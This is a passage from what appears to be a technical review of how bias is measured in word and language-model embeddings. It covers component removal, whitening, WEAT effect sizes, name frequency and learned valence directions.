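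The benchmarks also can't explain what happened to the race tests in GPT-2. SimLex-999 consists of ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a better score on it doesn't show that whitening improves the vectors for names such as *Darnell* or *Meredith*. Whitening reduces the weight of a dominant direction whether that direction contains a genuine racial association or is irrelevant.

Researchers could use ML-EAT, the method from Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, to tell in advance which models need correcting. It includes a check that flags models so anisotropic that cosine similarity becomes unreliable, but the check does not correct the vectors.

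The results for the seven models suggest that such a check is useful as a warning but a poor guide to how much the scores will change. GPT-2 and BERT are highly anisotropic, and half of their results changed significance. But RoBERTa had only one change with a mean cosine of .954, while word2vec had three with a mean cosine of .059. Variation in the dominant directions across the words in a test distorts the scores, and the mean cosine is a poor measure of that variation.

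### Why deletion and whitening may disagree

Both studies found that GPT-2's raw top-layer geometry gives misleading bias scores, but they differ on whether correcting it generally raises measured bias. Wolfe and Caliskan found that measured bias rose in eight tests after deletion and did not rise in two. Ono and colleagues found that it rose in six tests after whitening and fell in four, all of which pair names with pleasantness. At least two of those four tests must therefore have risen after deletion and fallen after whitening.

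The corrections themselves could produce such a split. Suppose the racial association in GPT-2 lies mainly along the twentieth principal component. Deleting the top eight would leave it at full strength and among the largest directions remaining. Whitening would give it the same weight as hundreds of directions that were originally much smaller. The measured association could then rise with deletion and fall with whitening for the same vectors. This is a guess about GPT-2, but researchers could check it by testing the components one at a time.

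The two studies also built their word vectors differently. Wolfe and Caliskan placed each name in one sentence with almost no context, whereas Ono and colleagues averaged over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. In Wikipedia, a first name usually comes just before a surname, and GPT-2's top layer largely represents what comes next. The averaged vector for *Tyrone* may therefore reflect likely surnames, as well as the topics of the articles that contain the name. Averaging also removes some of the variation between contexts. Ono and colleagues also averaged the vectors for the pieces of split words, although Wolfe and Caliskan had found that the last piece alone represents a word better in GPT-2.

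Such choices affect the scores before any correction. Ono and colleagues' raw race effects were already between 0.91 and 1.24, and an effect size cannot exceed 2. If the raw race effects in the bleached context were near zero or negative, they could increase by much more.

Finally, each correction depends on the vectors used to fit it. If Wolfe and Caliskan fitted theirs to words in the template, their eight components may differ from the top eight from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Ono and colleagues fitted the whitening to sentences but applied it to averaged word vectors. The averaged vectors probably vary in different ways from the sentence data, so the whitened test words may not have equal variance in every direction.

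Neither study applied both corrections to both kinds of word vector using the same reference sample. Doing so would take little computing power and would show whether the disagreement over race comes from the correction or the contexts.

### The same tests on next-word probabilities

Hodel and colleagues also ran the ten tests with their measure based on next-word probabilities. Even with no components removed, all ten effect sizes in GPT-2 were stereotype-congruent, including the three for race. The same was true of a larger GPT-2, with an average effect size of 0.95, and of two newer models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and its chat version.

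This supports the view that GPT-2 has learned the racial associations, even though the whitened scores for Race 2 and Race 3 are near zero. However, GPT-2's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tuned the prompts on GPT-2 with tests that included these ten. The two Mistral models are a better check, since the team did not tune the prompts on them.

Probabilities also need a correction. When Hodel and colleagues did not normalize the attribute words' probabilities to add up to 1, the correlation between GPT-2's valence scores and human ratings fell from .85 to .02 with one prompt and from .79 to −.37 with the other. This is probably because some target words make all the attribute words more probable, pleasant and unpleasant alike. That variation is much larger than the differences related to valence and hides them, much as a large coordinate does in cosine similarity.

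### What a larger effect size means

Even with perfect vectors, a rise in the WEAT effect size would not necessarily mean more bias. The formula divides the gap between two groups by the spread of the individual words' associations. If every male name has an association of 0.001 and every female name −0.001, the effect size is 2, the maximum. It is also 2 if the associations are 0.5 and −0.5. The effect size measures how consistently the groups differ, so it can be large even when the difference is tiny.

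Removing a noisy component can therefore raise the effect size without widening the gap. If the gap stays at 0.002 while the spread falls from 0.010 to 0.002, *d* rises from 0.2 to 1. It is fair to call this unmasking, because the same difference has become easier to detect, but the larger *d* does not mean that GPT-2's vectors contain five times as much bias as previously thought.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* uses proofs to show this problem and a related one. The effect size, *d*, can be zero even when individual words have strong associations. For example, if half of the mathematics words lean strongly male and half strongly female, and the arts words split the same way, the two groups have equal averages and *d* is zero.

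An experiment in the same paper uses real vectors to illustrate the difficulty. It compared stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, using two selections of titles. With the smaller selection, the two groups were more clearly separated by their association with gender, but the effect size was lower. The paper concludes that WEAT is suitable for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size.

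Using the undivided associations doesn't solve the problem, because a word's association can be no larger than the distance between the average directions of the two attribute sets, and that distance depends on the geometry of the space. In GPT-2's raw top layer, two vectors with the typical cosine of .997 are only about 0.08 apart once they are scaled to length 1. Associations there are bound to be small, and a correction can increase them just by moving the attribute words apart.

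The sign of an effect size is more dependable than its magnitude, because the spread is always positive and can't turn a negative gap into a positive one. When the instruments effect in GPT-2 went from −0.87 to 1.05, the order of the two groups therefore changed, whereas a rise from 0.30 to 0.59 could come from a smaller spread alone. Wolfe and Caliskan's count of eight tests combines any reversals of sign with any increases without a change of sign, so it is better evidence that the dominant directions interfere with the measurement than that they hide a particular amount of bias.

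## Why does the answer depend on how many components are removed?

Eight of GPT-2's ten bias tests shift towards the stereotype when eight components are removed (*k* = 8). Another *k* might have given a different count, since some effect sizes, especially those for names, vary with *k*. Wolfe and Caliskan plotted the valence score for every *k* from 0 to 12, but they plotted the bias tests only at *k* = 0 and *k* = 8, so the main text doesn't show which tests vary with *k* or by how much.

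### Valence as components are removed

The valence plot covers GPT-2's top layer in the bleached context, with one line for each of the three lexica. The paper gives exact figures for only two settings on Bellezza's lexicon, .32 before removal and .76 at *k* = 8. The source of the gain is clearer for XLNet. Removing the first component raised its top-layer score from .56 to .74, and removing four more raised it only to .76.

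Timkey and van Schijndel's work on single coordinates suggests that models differ in how many components need to be removed. In XLNet's top layer, one coordinate almost entirely determined which words appeared similar, whereas in GPT-2 they had to remove more than the largest coordinate before the pattern of similarity broke down. The rule of removing one component per hundred coordinates takes eight from both models, although XLNet seems to need only one removed.

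Nullification subtracts the mean vector before it deletes any components, but Wolfe and Caliskan don't say whether *k* = 0 in their plot means untouched vectors or vectors with the mean already subtracted. If the vectors are untouched, the step from 0 to 1 both subtracts the mean and deletes a component, so some of XLNet's jump to .74 may come from subtracting the mean. The subtraction is probably not the main cause, because Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone did not improve word similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet. A valence score for vectors with only the mean subtracted would settle the question.

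The valence score is a correlation over hundreds of words, so a few words that move the wrong way hardly affect it. A bias test uses only eight names per group, so each name affects the result much more, and a single name's association can reverse from one value of *k* to the next.

### A name that changes sides

Suppose PCA on a large sample of word vectors with mean zero produces three components. Each word's coordinates are its positions along these components, in order of decreasing variance. The pleasant word *P* is at (2, 1, 1), the unpleasant word *U* is at (−2, −1, −1), and a name *x* is at (3, −2, 1). Removing a component deletes the first remaining coordinate of every word.

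| *k* | What is left of *x* | What is left of *P* | Sum of products | Product of lengths | cos(*x*, *P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 | √14 × √6 ≈ 9.17 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16 | −0.32 |
| 2 | (1) | (1) | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.00 |

Because *U* is the exact opposite of *P*, its cosine with the name always has the opposite sign to *P*'s. The name is therefore closer to the pleasant word at *k* = 0 and *k* = 2, and closer to the unpleasant word at *k* = 1. With only one attribute word on each side, the SC-WEAT effect size goes from its maximum of 2 to its minimum of −2, then back to 2.

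In the column of sums, the first component contributes 6, the second −2 and the third 1. Deleting the first removes the largest positive term, so the second outweighs the third. Deleting the second as well leaves only the third. The effect of deleting a component also depends on which others remain. If we delete only the second, the cosine is 0.99.

The geometry alone doesn't determine which of these answers is right. If the first component reflects a push towards common next words, as the frequent-token account suggests for some models, its value of 6 is irrelevant to pleasantness and *k* = 0 is misleading. But if the second component holds real information about how people use the name, *k* = 2 is misleading too. GPT-2 still has 760 directions after eight deletions, so no cosine will jump to 1 as it does in this example. But its associations are small differences between nearly equal averages,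 so a small change can reverse their sign.

### What each removal changes

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that a ranking by variance can be misleading even if PCA uses only words chosen for their meaning. In a version with simple numbers, two female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The first coordinate separates the genders perfectly, but the words vary more along the second, so PCA ranks the second first. Removing only the top component would leave the gender difference intact, and removing both would leave nothing.

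Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied how bias scores change as *k* grows in three sets of static word vectors (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). They ran PCA on the differences between the vectors of paired words such as *he* and *she*. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance and the first ten for more than 93%. They then removed the components from the vectors, cumulatively and individually.

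When Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, the average position of gender-neutral words along the gender direction moved almost to zero. This is expected if the gender direction is that first component, as it usually is in this kind of work. The WEAT results are more informative. As they removed more components, the score sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and the pattern differed between sets of vectors. When they removed components one at a time, no single component had a strong effect. Their WEAT score is a difference between associations that isn't divided by a standard deviation, so a changing denominator can't explain the reversals.

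These components come from gendered pairs and may have little in common with the dominant directions of a whole vocabulary. But if a gender score doesn't change steadily even as researchers remove directions chosen for gender, there is little reason to expect steady change when they remove directions chosen only for variance.

The standard effect size also adds instability, because each removal changes its denominator as well as the gap between the groups. Removal also shortens some vectors more than others. If most of a word vector's length lies along the deleted component, its cosines then depend entirely on the few small coordinates that remain, including any noise in them.

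These shifts are larger when the word sets are small. Suppose a test has two groups of eight names, and every name has an association of 0.01 in one group and −0.01 in the other. The effect size is then 2, the maximum. If removing another component changes one name's association from 0.01 to −0.01, the effect size falls to 1.76. With 32 names in each group, the same change would lower it only to 1.94.

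The components also depend on the words used to find them. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, used several word lists to find top components in static vectors and removed them. In fastText, the effect size for associating mathematics with men and the arts with women was 1.19 before removal. It was 1.08 when the components came from pronouns, 0.71 when they came from a longer list of gendered words and 0.12 when they came from first names. The choice of list made much less difference in GloVe, where the effect size was 1.09 before removal and between 0.89 and 1.07 after.

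The number and choice of words also affect which components PCA finds. PCA on 399 words can find at most 398 components, however many coordinates the vectors have. If the eighth and ninth components have almost the same variance, a different sample of words may swap their order or produce two mixtures of them. Two researchers using different samples could then remove different directions even if both choose *k* = 8.

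### Why names are fragile

Names differ from words such as *tulip* or *gift* in ways that interact with the dominant directions. Many names are rare, and their frequency varies between social groups. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) labelled 3,757 US first names by the gender and racial group of most people with each name. They counted how often the names appear in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and checked which ones GPT-2 represents with a single token.

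| Group | Median count, women's names | Median count, men's names | Single-token share, women's names | Single-token share, men's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,142 | 13,593 | .211 | .535 |
| Black | 1,034 | 12,138 | .541 | .438 |
| Hispanic | 679 | 2,215 | .085 | .243 |
| Asian | 1,458 | 4,172 | .250 | .376 |

The .541 for Black women's names is probably a misprint. It is higher than the figure for white men's names, which the paper describes as the highest in every model, and the corresponding share in the other three models is at most .162.

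By these medians, white men's names are more than six times as common as white women's names, while white and Black men's names differ by only about 12%. A component that tracks frequency could therefore affect a test of male against female names at least as much as a test of race. The WEAT name lists are small, though, and their frequencies may not follow the medians.

In GPT-2, more common names are more likely to have their own token (rank correlation .772). Other names are split into pieces that may also occur in unrelated words. Nearly all of the pleasant and unpleasant attribute words are single tokens in GPT-2, so a bias test often compares split names with whole words.

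The vectors of split names also vary less with context in GPT-2's top layer than those of single-token names. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 Reddit sentences and measured how similar each name's vectors were across them. The average cosine similarity in that layer was .974 for split names and .810 for single-token names. If one of the dominant components partly reflects this difference, removing it will move some names much more than others, for reasons unrelated to pleasantness.

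It's less clear that rarity makes names look unpleasant in GPT-2. The same study correlated the frequency of non-white names with their association with pleasantness, using the layer of each model that best matched human valence ratings. In BERT, the correlation was .492 with the list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, so rarer names looked less pleasant. It was −.021 with the shorter list of eight words per side, which is also the list in the Race 3 test. In GPT-2, the correlation was close to zero with both lists. That result is for layer 7, so it doesn't rule out a frequency effect in the top layer, but it is evidence against a general one. (Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a separate finding from the paper, about similarity between layers, because of a bug in the code.)

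The evidence for frequency effects is stronger in static vectors. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and measured how much more closely each area's vectors associated pleasantness with white names than with Black names.

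The scores seem to reflect how rare Black names are in an area's tweets more than residents' prejudice. They correlated at .23 with residents' average implicit association test results, and the relationship held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. But it fell to .06 when van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets relative to white names. Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where fewer Black people live, so they end up closer to negative words there.

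Four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation also lost their significant relationship with the WEAT scores after controlling for name frequency. Even before this control, three of them had the opposite relationship to the one expected, with *lower* WEAT bias in areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action or more residential segregation. The relationships did not necessarily disappear, though. The coefficient for segregation was −.12 with both the standard controls and the control for name frequency, but it was significant only with the standard controls.

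An experiment with shuffled text shows more directly that frequency can create an association. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, made five copies of English Wikipedia with the words in random order. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so no word had a real association with men or women. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on the shuffled text, and common words still came out as male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. They think this is probably because the male reference words are more common than the female ones. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and *she* 3.5 million times. A measure based directly on how often words occur together showed no clear dependence on frequency.

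Removing a frequency component could therefore make a name test more accurate by deleting a false association. It could also delete a real one, if people write about rare and common names differently. GPT-2's vectors don't come from co-occurrence counts, so these results show a possible problem but don't establish that it occurs in GPT-2.

Popularity also affects how current models choose between names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), several models choosing between two names tended to choose more popular names and those more associated with white people, while the number of tokens in a name did not seem to matter. Order had the largest effect, and the models were between 2.49 and 22.08 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. Tokenization may therefore distort name vectors without much effect on a model's choices.

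### Removing one chosen component

Most studies remove the top *k* components together. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) removed only one, chosen by trial. They wanted to improve Hard Debias, a 2016 method that derives a gender direction from ten word pairs such as *she* and *he* and removes it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. They suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they retrained GloVe on text with extra sentences containing *boy*, the length of the difference between the vectors for *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*.

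Double-Hard Debias chooses which component to remove by testing each candidate on the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors. It removes the candidate, applies Hard Debias, and clusters the words into two groups. If the groups still match the gender labels, the vectors still contain gender information. The method selects the candidate whose removal brings the match closest to 50%, the result expected by chance.

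The best component to remove was the second in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. Both sets of vectors have 300 coordinates, so the one-per-hundred rule would remove the first three components, which include the best one for GloVe but not the best one for word2vec.

| Measure | Original | Hard Debias | One component removed, then Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering match, GloVe | 100.0% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
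| Clustering match, word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| WEAT career/family, GloVe | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| WEAT mathematics/arts, GloVe | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| WEAT science/arts, GloVe | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Removing the extra component clearly changed the clustering results but barely changed the WEAT results in GloVe. A researcher who used only WEAT would conclude that the component was irrelevant to gender bias. The component also affected a system trained with the vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On one set of sentences, the system's accuracy score was 29.0 points higher when the right answer matched a gender stereotype. Hard Debias alone reduced this gap to 19.7 points, and removing the extra component before applying Hard Debias reduced it to 7.7.

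Wang and colleagues call the component they removed a frequency direction, but they chose it because removing it helped and didn't check how well it tracked frequency. It could itself contain gender information. They also don't make clear whether they ran PCA on the whole vocabulary or only on the 1,000 strongly gendered words. If they used only the gendered words, a top component is quite likely to involve gender. Either way, one component well down the ranking can matter more than several above it.

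### Choosing *k*

Researchers can apply Mu and Viswanath's rule of removing one component per hundred coordinates before they see any bias scores, but the number of coordinates is a poor guide to how many directions are dominant. Wolfe and Caliskan did not always follow the rule. They removed eight components from GPT-2's top layer, two from layer 8 and five from XLNet. These choices may all be reasonable, but each gives researchers some freedom to influence the result.

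Tuning *k* on valence seems more principled, because the human ratings provide a standard that the bias tests lack. Researchers would pick the *k* with the highest valence score and then run the bias tests once. But the peak may be too flat to identify a single value. XLNet scored .74 at *k* = 1 and .76 at *k* = 5, a negligible difference for valence, yet the results for names could change a lot between the two. A *k* that works for the pleasantness of ordinary words may also be wrong for names, or for the tests that involve careers and mathematics instead of pleasantness. Researchers should also choose *k* on one set of words and report the valence score on another, because the highest score on the words used for tuning will be somewhat inflated.

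Tuning *k* on the bias tests is the worst option, because a researcher could pick the value that shows the stereotype they expect or the one that makes the model look fair.

Soft methods avoid choosing a cutoff. One is whitening, which Ono and colleagues applied to the same ten tests. Another is the **conceptor**, a matrix that identifies the directions in which a set of vectors is largest. Researchers subtract it from the identity matrix and apply the result to the vectors, which multiplies a word's position along each component *i* by

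$$g_i=\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\lambda_i+\alpha^{-2}}$$

Here λ is the average squared position of the words along the component, and α controls the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a component with λ = 100 shrinks to about 1% of its size, one with λ = 1 shrinks to half, and one with λ = 0.01 barely changes. The correction removes no component completely, but the strongest one's typical size falls from 10 to about 0.1, while the middle one's falls from 1 to 0.5. The strongest therefore ends up with less influence than the middle one, whereas whitening would make them equal.

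Karve and colleagues note that conceptors fitted to a complete vocabulary had earlier beaten Mu and Viswanath's method on word similarity. In their own study, they fitted conceptors to lists of gendered words to reduce bias, and the results depended heavily on the list. In GloVe, the mathematics effect fell from 1.09 to 1.04 with pronouns, 0.20 with first names and −0.52 with a longer list of gendered words. In BERT, the career effect rose slightly from 1.21 to 1.31 with pronouns and fell to 0.63 with all the lists combined. Soft methods therefore replace the choice of *k* with a choice of α and a sample, which can matter just as much.

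The safest approach is to report each bias test's results for every number of components removed, with separate points for the untouched vectors and for the vectors with only the mean subtracted. *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sweep over PCA settings, partly to limit researchers' freedom to pick a convenient one. The method in that paper relates the meaning of words in people's writing to psychological differences between the writers.

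Testing across the full curve produces more false positives. Ten tests at 13 values of *k* give 130 *p*-values, and six or seven of them would fall below .05 on average even if no association existed. Researchers should therefore choose their main value of *k* before they run the bias tests and use the rest of the curve to check the result. If an effect keeps its sign from *k* = 1 to *k* = 12, the choice of *k* hardly matters. If it is positive at 7, negative at 8 and positive again at 9, none of the three results reliably shows which group the model's vectors favour.

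## Where in the hidden state are valence and group attitudes found?

Nullification removes directions according to how much words vary along them, whether or not those directions relate to valence. Researchers can also take words that people find pleasant or unpleasant and learn the direction that best separates them. This method leaves the hidden states intact, so researchers don't have to choose *k*.

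### A direction learned from labelled words

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, took the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the VAST experiment and gave each one to a language model by itself, after a start-of-text marker. At each layer, they trained a linear support vector classifier on the 50 hidden states. This classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones. If several boundaries would work, it selects the one farthest from the nearest words on either side.

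Let *x*ᵢ be the hidden state of a word and *y*ᵢ its label, +1 for pleasant and −1 for unpleasant. The basic version of the classifier finds the vector *u* and the number *b* that solve

$$\min_{u,b}\ \lVert u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(u\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every word } i$$

The gap between the two groups has a width of 2/‖*u*‖, so the shortest *u* gives the widest gap. This vector is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the pleasant side, which makes it the valence direction. A new word with hidden state *h* then gets the score

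$$S(h)=\frac{h\cdot u}{u\cdot u}$$

The earlier four-word vocabulary shows why this helps. The pleasant words are at (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the unpleasant words at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The words differ most along the horizontal axis, so *u* is (0, 1). The large horizontal coordinate stays in the vectors but has zero weight in the score. Both pleasant words therefore score 1 and both unpleasant words score −1, even though the two pleasant words have a cosine similarity of −0.98.

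Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested both the learned direction and ordinary SC-WEAT scores, which are based on cosine similarity, against the human ratings of Bellezza's 399 words. The table shows the correlations in five models.

| Model | Projection, best layer | Projection, top layer | Cosine, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | .87 (layer 16 of 24) | .81 | .56 |
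| T5 | .86 (layer 4 of 12) | .83 | .78 |
| XLNet | .82 (layer 4 of 12) | .74 | .39 |
| ALBERT | .89 (layer 0 of 12) | .73 | .53 |
| RoBERTa | .66 (layer 4 of 12) | .48 | .33 |

Projection beat cosine similarity in the top layer of every model. In GPT-Neo, the two methods differ by at most about .06 in layers 1 to 20, and most of the gap appears in the last two layers. XLNet's .74 is close to the .76 that Wolfe and Caliskan reached by removing five components from its top layer, although the words appeared in different contexts. Learning a direction and removing the largest components therefore seem to recover much the same information.

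Even with projection, ALBERT's score falls from .89 in the first layer to .73 in the last, and RoBERTa's is only .48 in the top layer. Some valence may actually become harder to extract in the upper layers of these models, or 50 words may be too few to find the valence direction there.

The correlation with human ratings matters much more than how well the classifier separates its own 50 words. GPT-Neo's hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, so a flat boundary can almost always separate 50 points, even if they are labelled at random. Some of the 50 words are probably also in Bellezza's lexicon, which would slightly inflate both methods' scores.

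### The valence of "person"

Most of the bias tests described so far measure the vector of a group word or a name. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how group words affect the word *person* when it comes after them. They wrote 4,096 descriptions, one for each way of choosing a word from each of twelve pairs. Every description ends in "person", as in "a young thin ... female person". For any one pair, the descriptions divide into two halves that differ only in which word of the pair they contain.

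The researchers projected the top-layer hidden state of *person* onto the valence direction. The effect size is the difference between the two halves divided by the standard deviation over all the descriptions. In the table, a positive value means that *person* is more pleasant after the first word of the pair.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| young / old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
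| thin / fat | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| tall / short | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.86 |
| smart / stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| educated / ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| literate / illiterate | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| affluent / destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| white / black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
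| heterosexual / homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| cisgender / transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| male / female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

Of the 60 effect sizes, 41 are positive. Only the pairs for sexual orientation and gender identity are positive in all five models. The largest averages are 0.60 for gender identity, 0.48 for social class and 0.42 for sexual orientation.

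The effect for race is small and changes sign between models. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that English writers seldom mention that a person is white, so the phrase "white person" is unusual in itself. *Black* and *white* are also ordinary colour words, unlike the names used in standard race tests. The result therefore doesn't contradict the associations that other methods find for names.

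Word choice could explain part of the other effects too. The researchers tried to pair words of similar frequency, but *transgender* is about 20 times as common as *cisgender* in their reference corpus of books, and *Christian* is about 14 times as common as *Muslim*. Many writers now prefer *gay* to *homosexual*, so some of the effect for sexual orientation may come from the word rather than the group. The very small *p*-values don't rule this out, because they reflect thousands of descriptions that recombine the same 24 words in a fixed order.

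A large effect size for one pair also limits the effect sizes of the others. If a pair has effect size *d*, half of the descriptions lie on average *d*/2 standard deviations above the mean and half lie *d*/2 below, so the pair accounts for *d*²/4 of the variance. Because the design is balanced, the pairs' shares add up, and their total can't exceed 1. The twelve pairs account for about 87% of the variance in GPT-Neo and 39% in T5, and particular combinations of words account for the rest. GPT-Neo's low effect size for gender identity (0.24) therefore doesn't mean that the word *transgender* has little effect in that model.

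A further experiment on GPT-Neo supports this. It used only the pairs for race, sex, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. Taking one word from each pair, in every combination and order, gives 3,840 descriptions. Each word appears in half of them, but 99.7% of the most unpleasant tenth contain *homosexual* and 93.2% contain *transgender*. Of the most pleasant tenth, 93.8% contain *heterosexual* and 70.1% contain *cisgender*.

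Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-Neo, the largest and best of their five models, is the most biased, because six of its effect sizes are at least 0.50. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size on bias, because the models also differ in design and training data, and each effect size depends on the other eleven pairs.

### Warmth, competence and newer models

A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can miss a stereotype that is favourable in one respect and unfavourable in another. Social psychologists often distinguish warmth from competence, and stereotypes tend to credit women with warmth and men with competence. In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) computed a direction for each trait in twelve models. They averaged the hidden states of words for high warmth or high competence, subtracted the average for the opposite words,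 and projected 100 female and 100 male names onto the resulting directions.

In ten of the models, female names scored significantly higher on warmth and male names significantly higher on competence. In GPT-Neo, female names scored higher on both, and in OLMo the difference in competence was not significant. These opposite associations could partly cancel out on a single valence scale, which may be one reason four of the five effects for *male* and *female* in the "person" test are small.

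A learned direction can still need a correction for large constant values. In the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, Schuster and colleagues used the sign of each new word's projection to predict whether it meant high or low competence. Accuracy was only 33%, but rose to 71% when they first subtracted the mean projection. The words were in a reasonable order along the direction, but their projections were centered well away from zero. Such a shift doesn't change correlations or effect sizes, so it would not have affected the results for "person".

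*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the support vector method to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Projections from the last piece of each split word correlated with Bellezza's ratings at .75 to .87, so the method carries over to newer and larger models. With the first piece, the correlations were .37 to .71.

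Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the same kind of twelve-word descriptions, asked whether each fitted common expectations, and asked the models to reconsider. The variance in the valence of *person* across descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, averaged over three ways of asking. It still fell by 55% to 82% with the one that included no explicit guidance about bias, so much of the fall may come from repeating the description in a longer conversation.

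The effect sizes for individual pairs fell less consistently, in about 53% to 70% of cases depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues interpret the consistent rises as reflection amplifying bias. But an effect size can grow just because the spread shrinks. If the variance falls by 80% and the gap halves, the effect size still rises by 12%.

The evidence from the models' answers doesn't have this problem. Llama-3-8B first judged many descriptions contrary to common expectations. After reflection, it switched to the neutral answer for 86.5% of those with *heterosexual* but only 48.1% of those with *homosexual*.

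### Valence as a first component

Researchers have also found valence in newer models by building a vector for each of several emotions and running PCA on those vectors. The first component is often valence. This method doesn't require training a classifier on pleasant and unpleasant words.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* used 211,225 short texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, it averaged the hidden states at the last token of the matching texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component of the 27 emotion vectors correlated at up to .89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion names. A weighted combination of several components raised the correlation to .97.

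Twenty-seven points are easy to fit, so a better test is how well the resulting direction predicts the valence of other words. At layer 6, a fairly early layer, projections onto it correlated at .71 with human valence ratings of the 44,728 words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, explaining about half of the variance. The best correlation for arousal was only .23.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* used far less text. It started with nine very short stories, eight evoking different emotions and one neutral, and had a language model write 50 paraphrases of each. In the 14 models tested, the first principal component of the nine stories' average vectors explained 41% to 58% of their variance.

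In Qwen3-4B, this component separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of .832. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give .5. Random directions scored about .51. When nonsense words replaced the content words of the nine stories, the AUC fell to about .52, so the result depends on the stories' meaning and not just their grammar.

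The paper also presents .832 as nearly equal to the score of a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled sentences, but it gives that classifier's score as .837 in some places and .951 in another. If .951 is correct, the nine stories score well below the classifier. The method failed in three older small models, whose valence directions correlated at .28 or less with viewers' ratings of 28 film clips, compared with .93 or more in Mistral-7B and six sizes of Qwen3.

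In a larger Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over that emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. According to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, an essay about the study, the first principal component of these vectors correlated with human valence ratings at .81.

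The emotion vectors also respond to implied meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages from a user who has taken a painkiller and changed only the number of milligrams. Activity along the emotion vectors shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Valence also comes first when the vectors represent many kinds of meaning. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as *soft–hard* and *beautiful–ugly*. For each of 32 scales, the study built a direction in two Llama models by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings at more than .3 on the weakest scale and more than .8 on the strongest.

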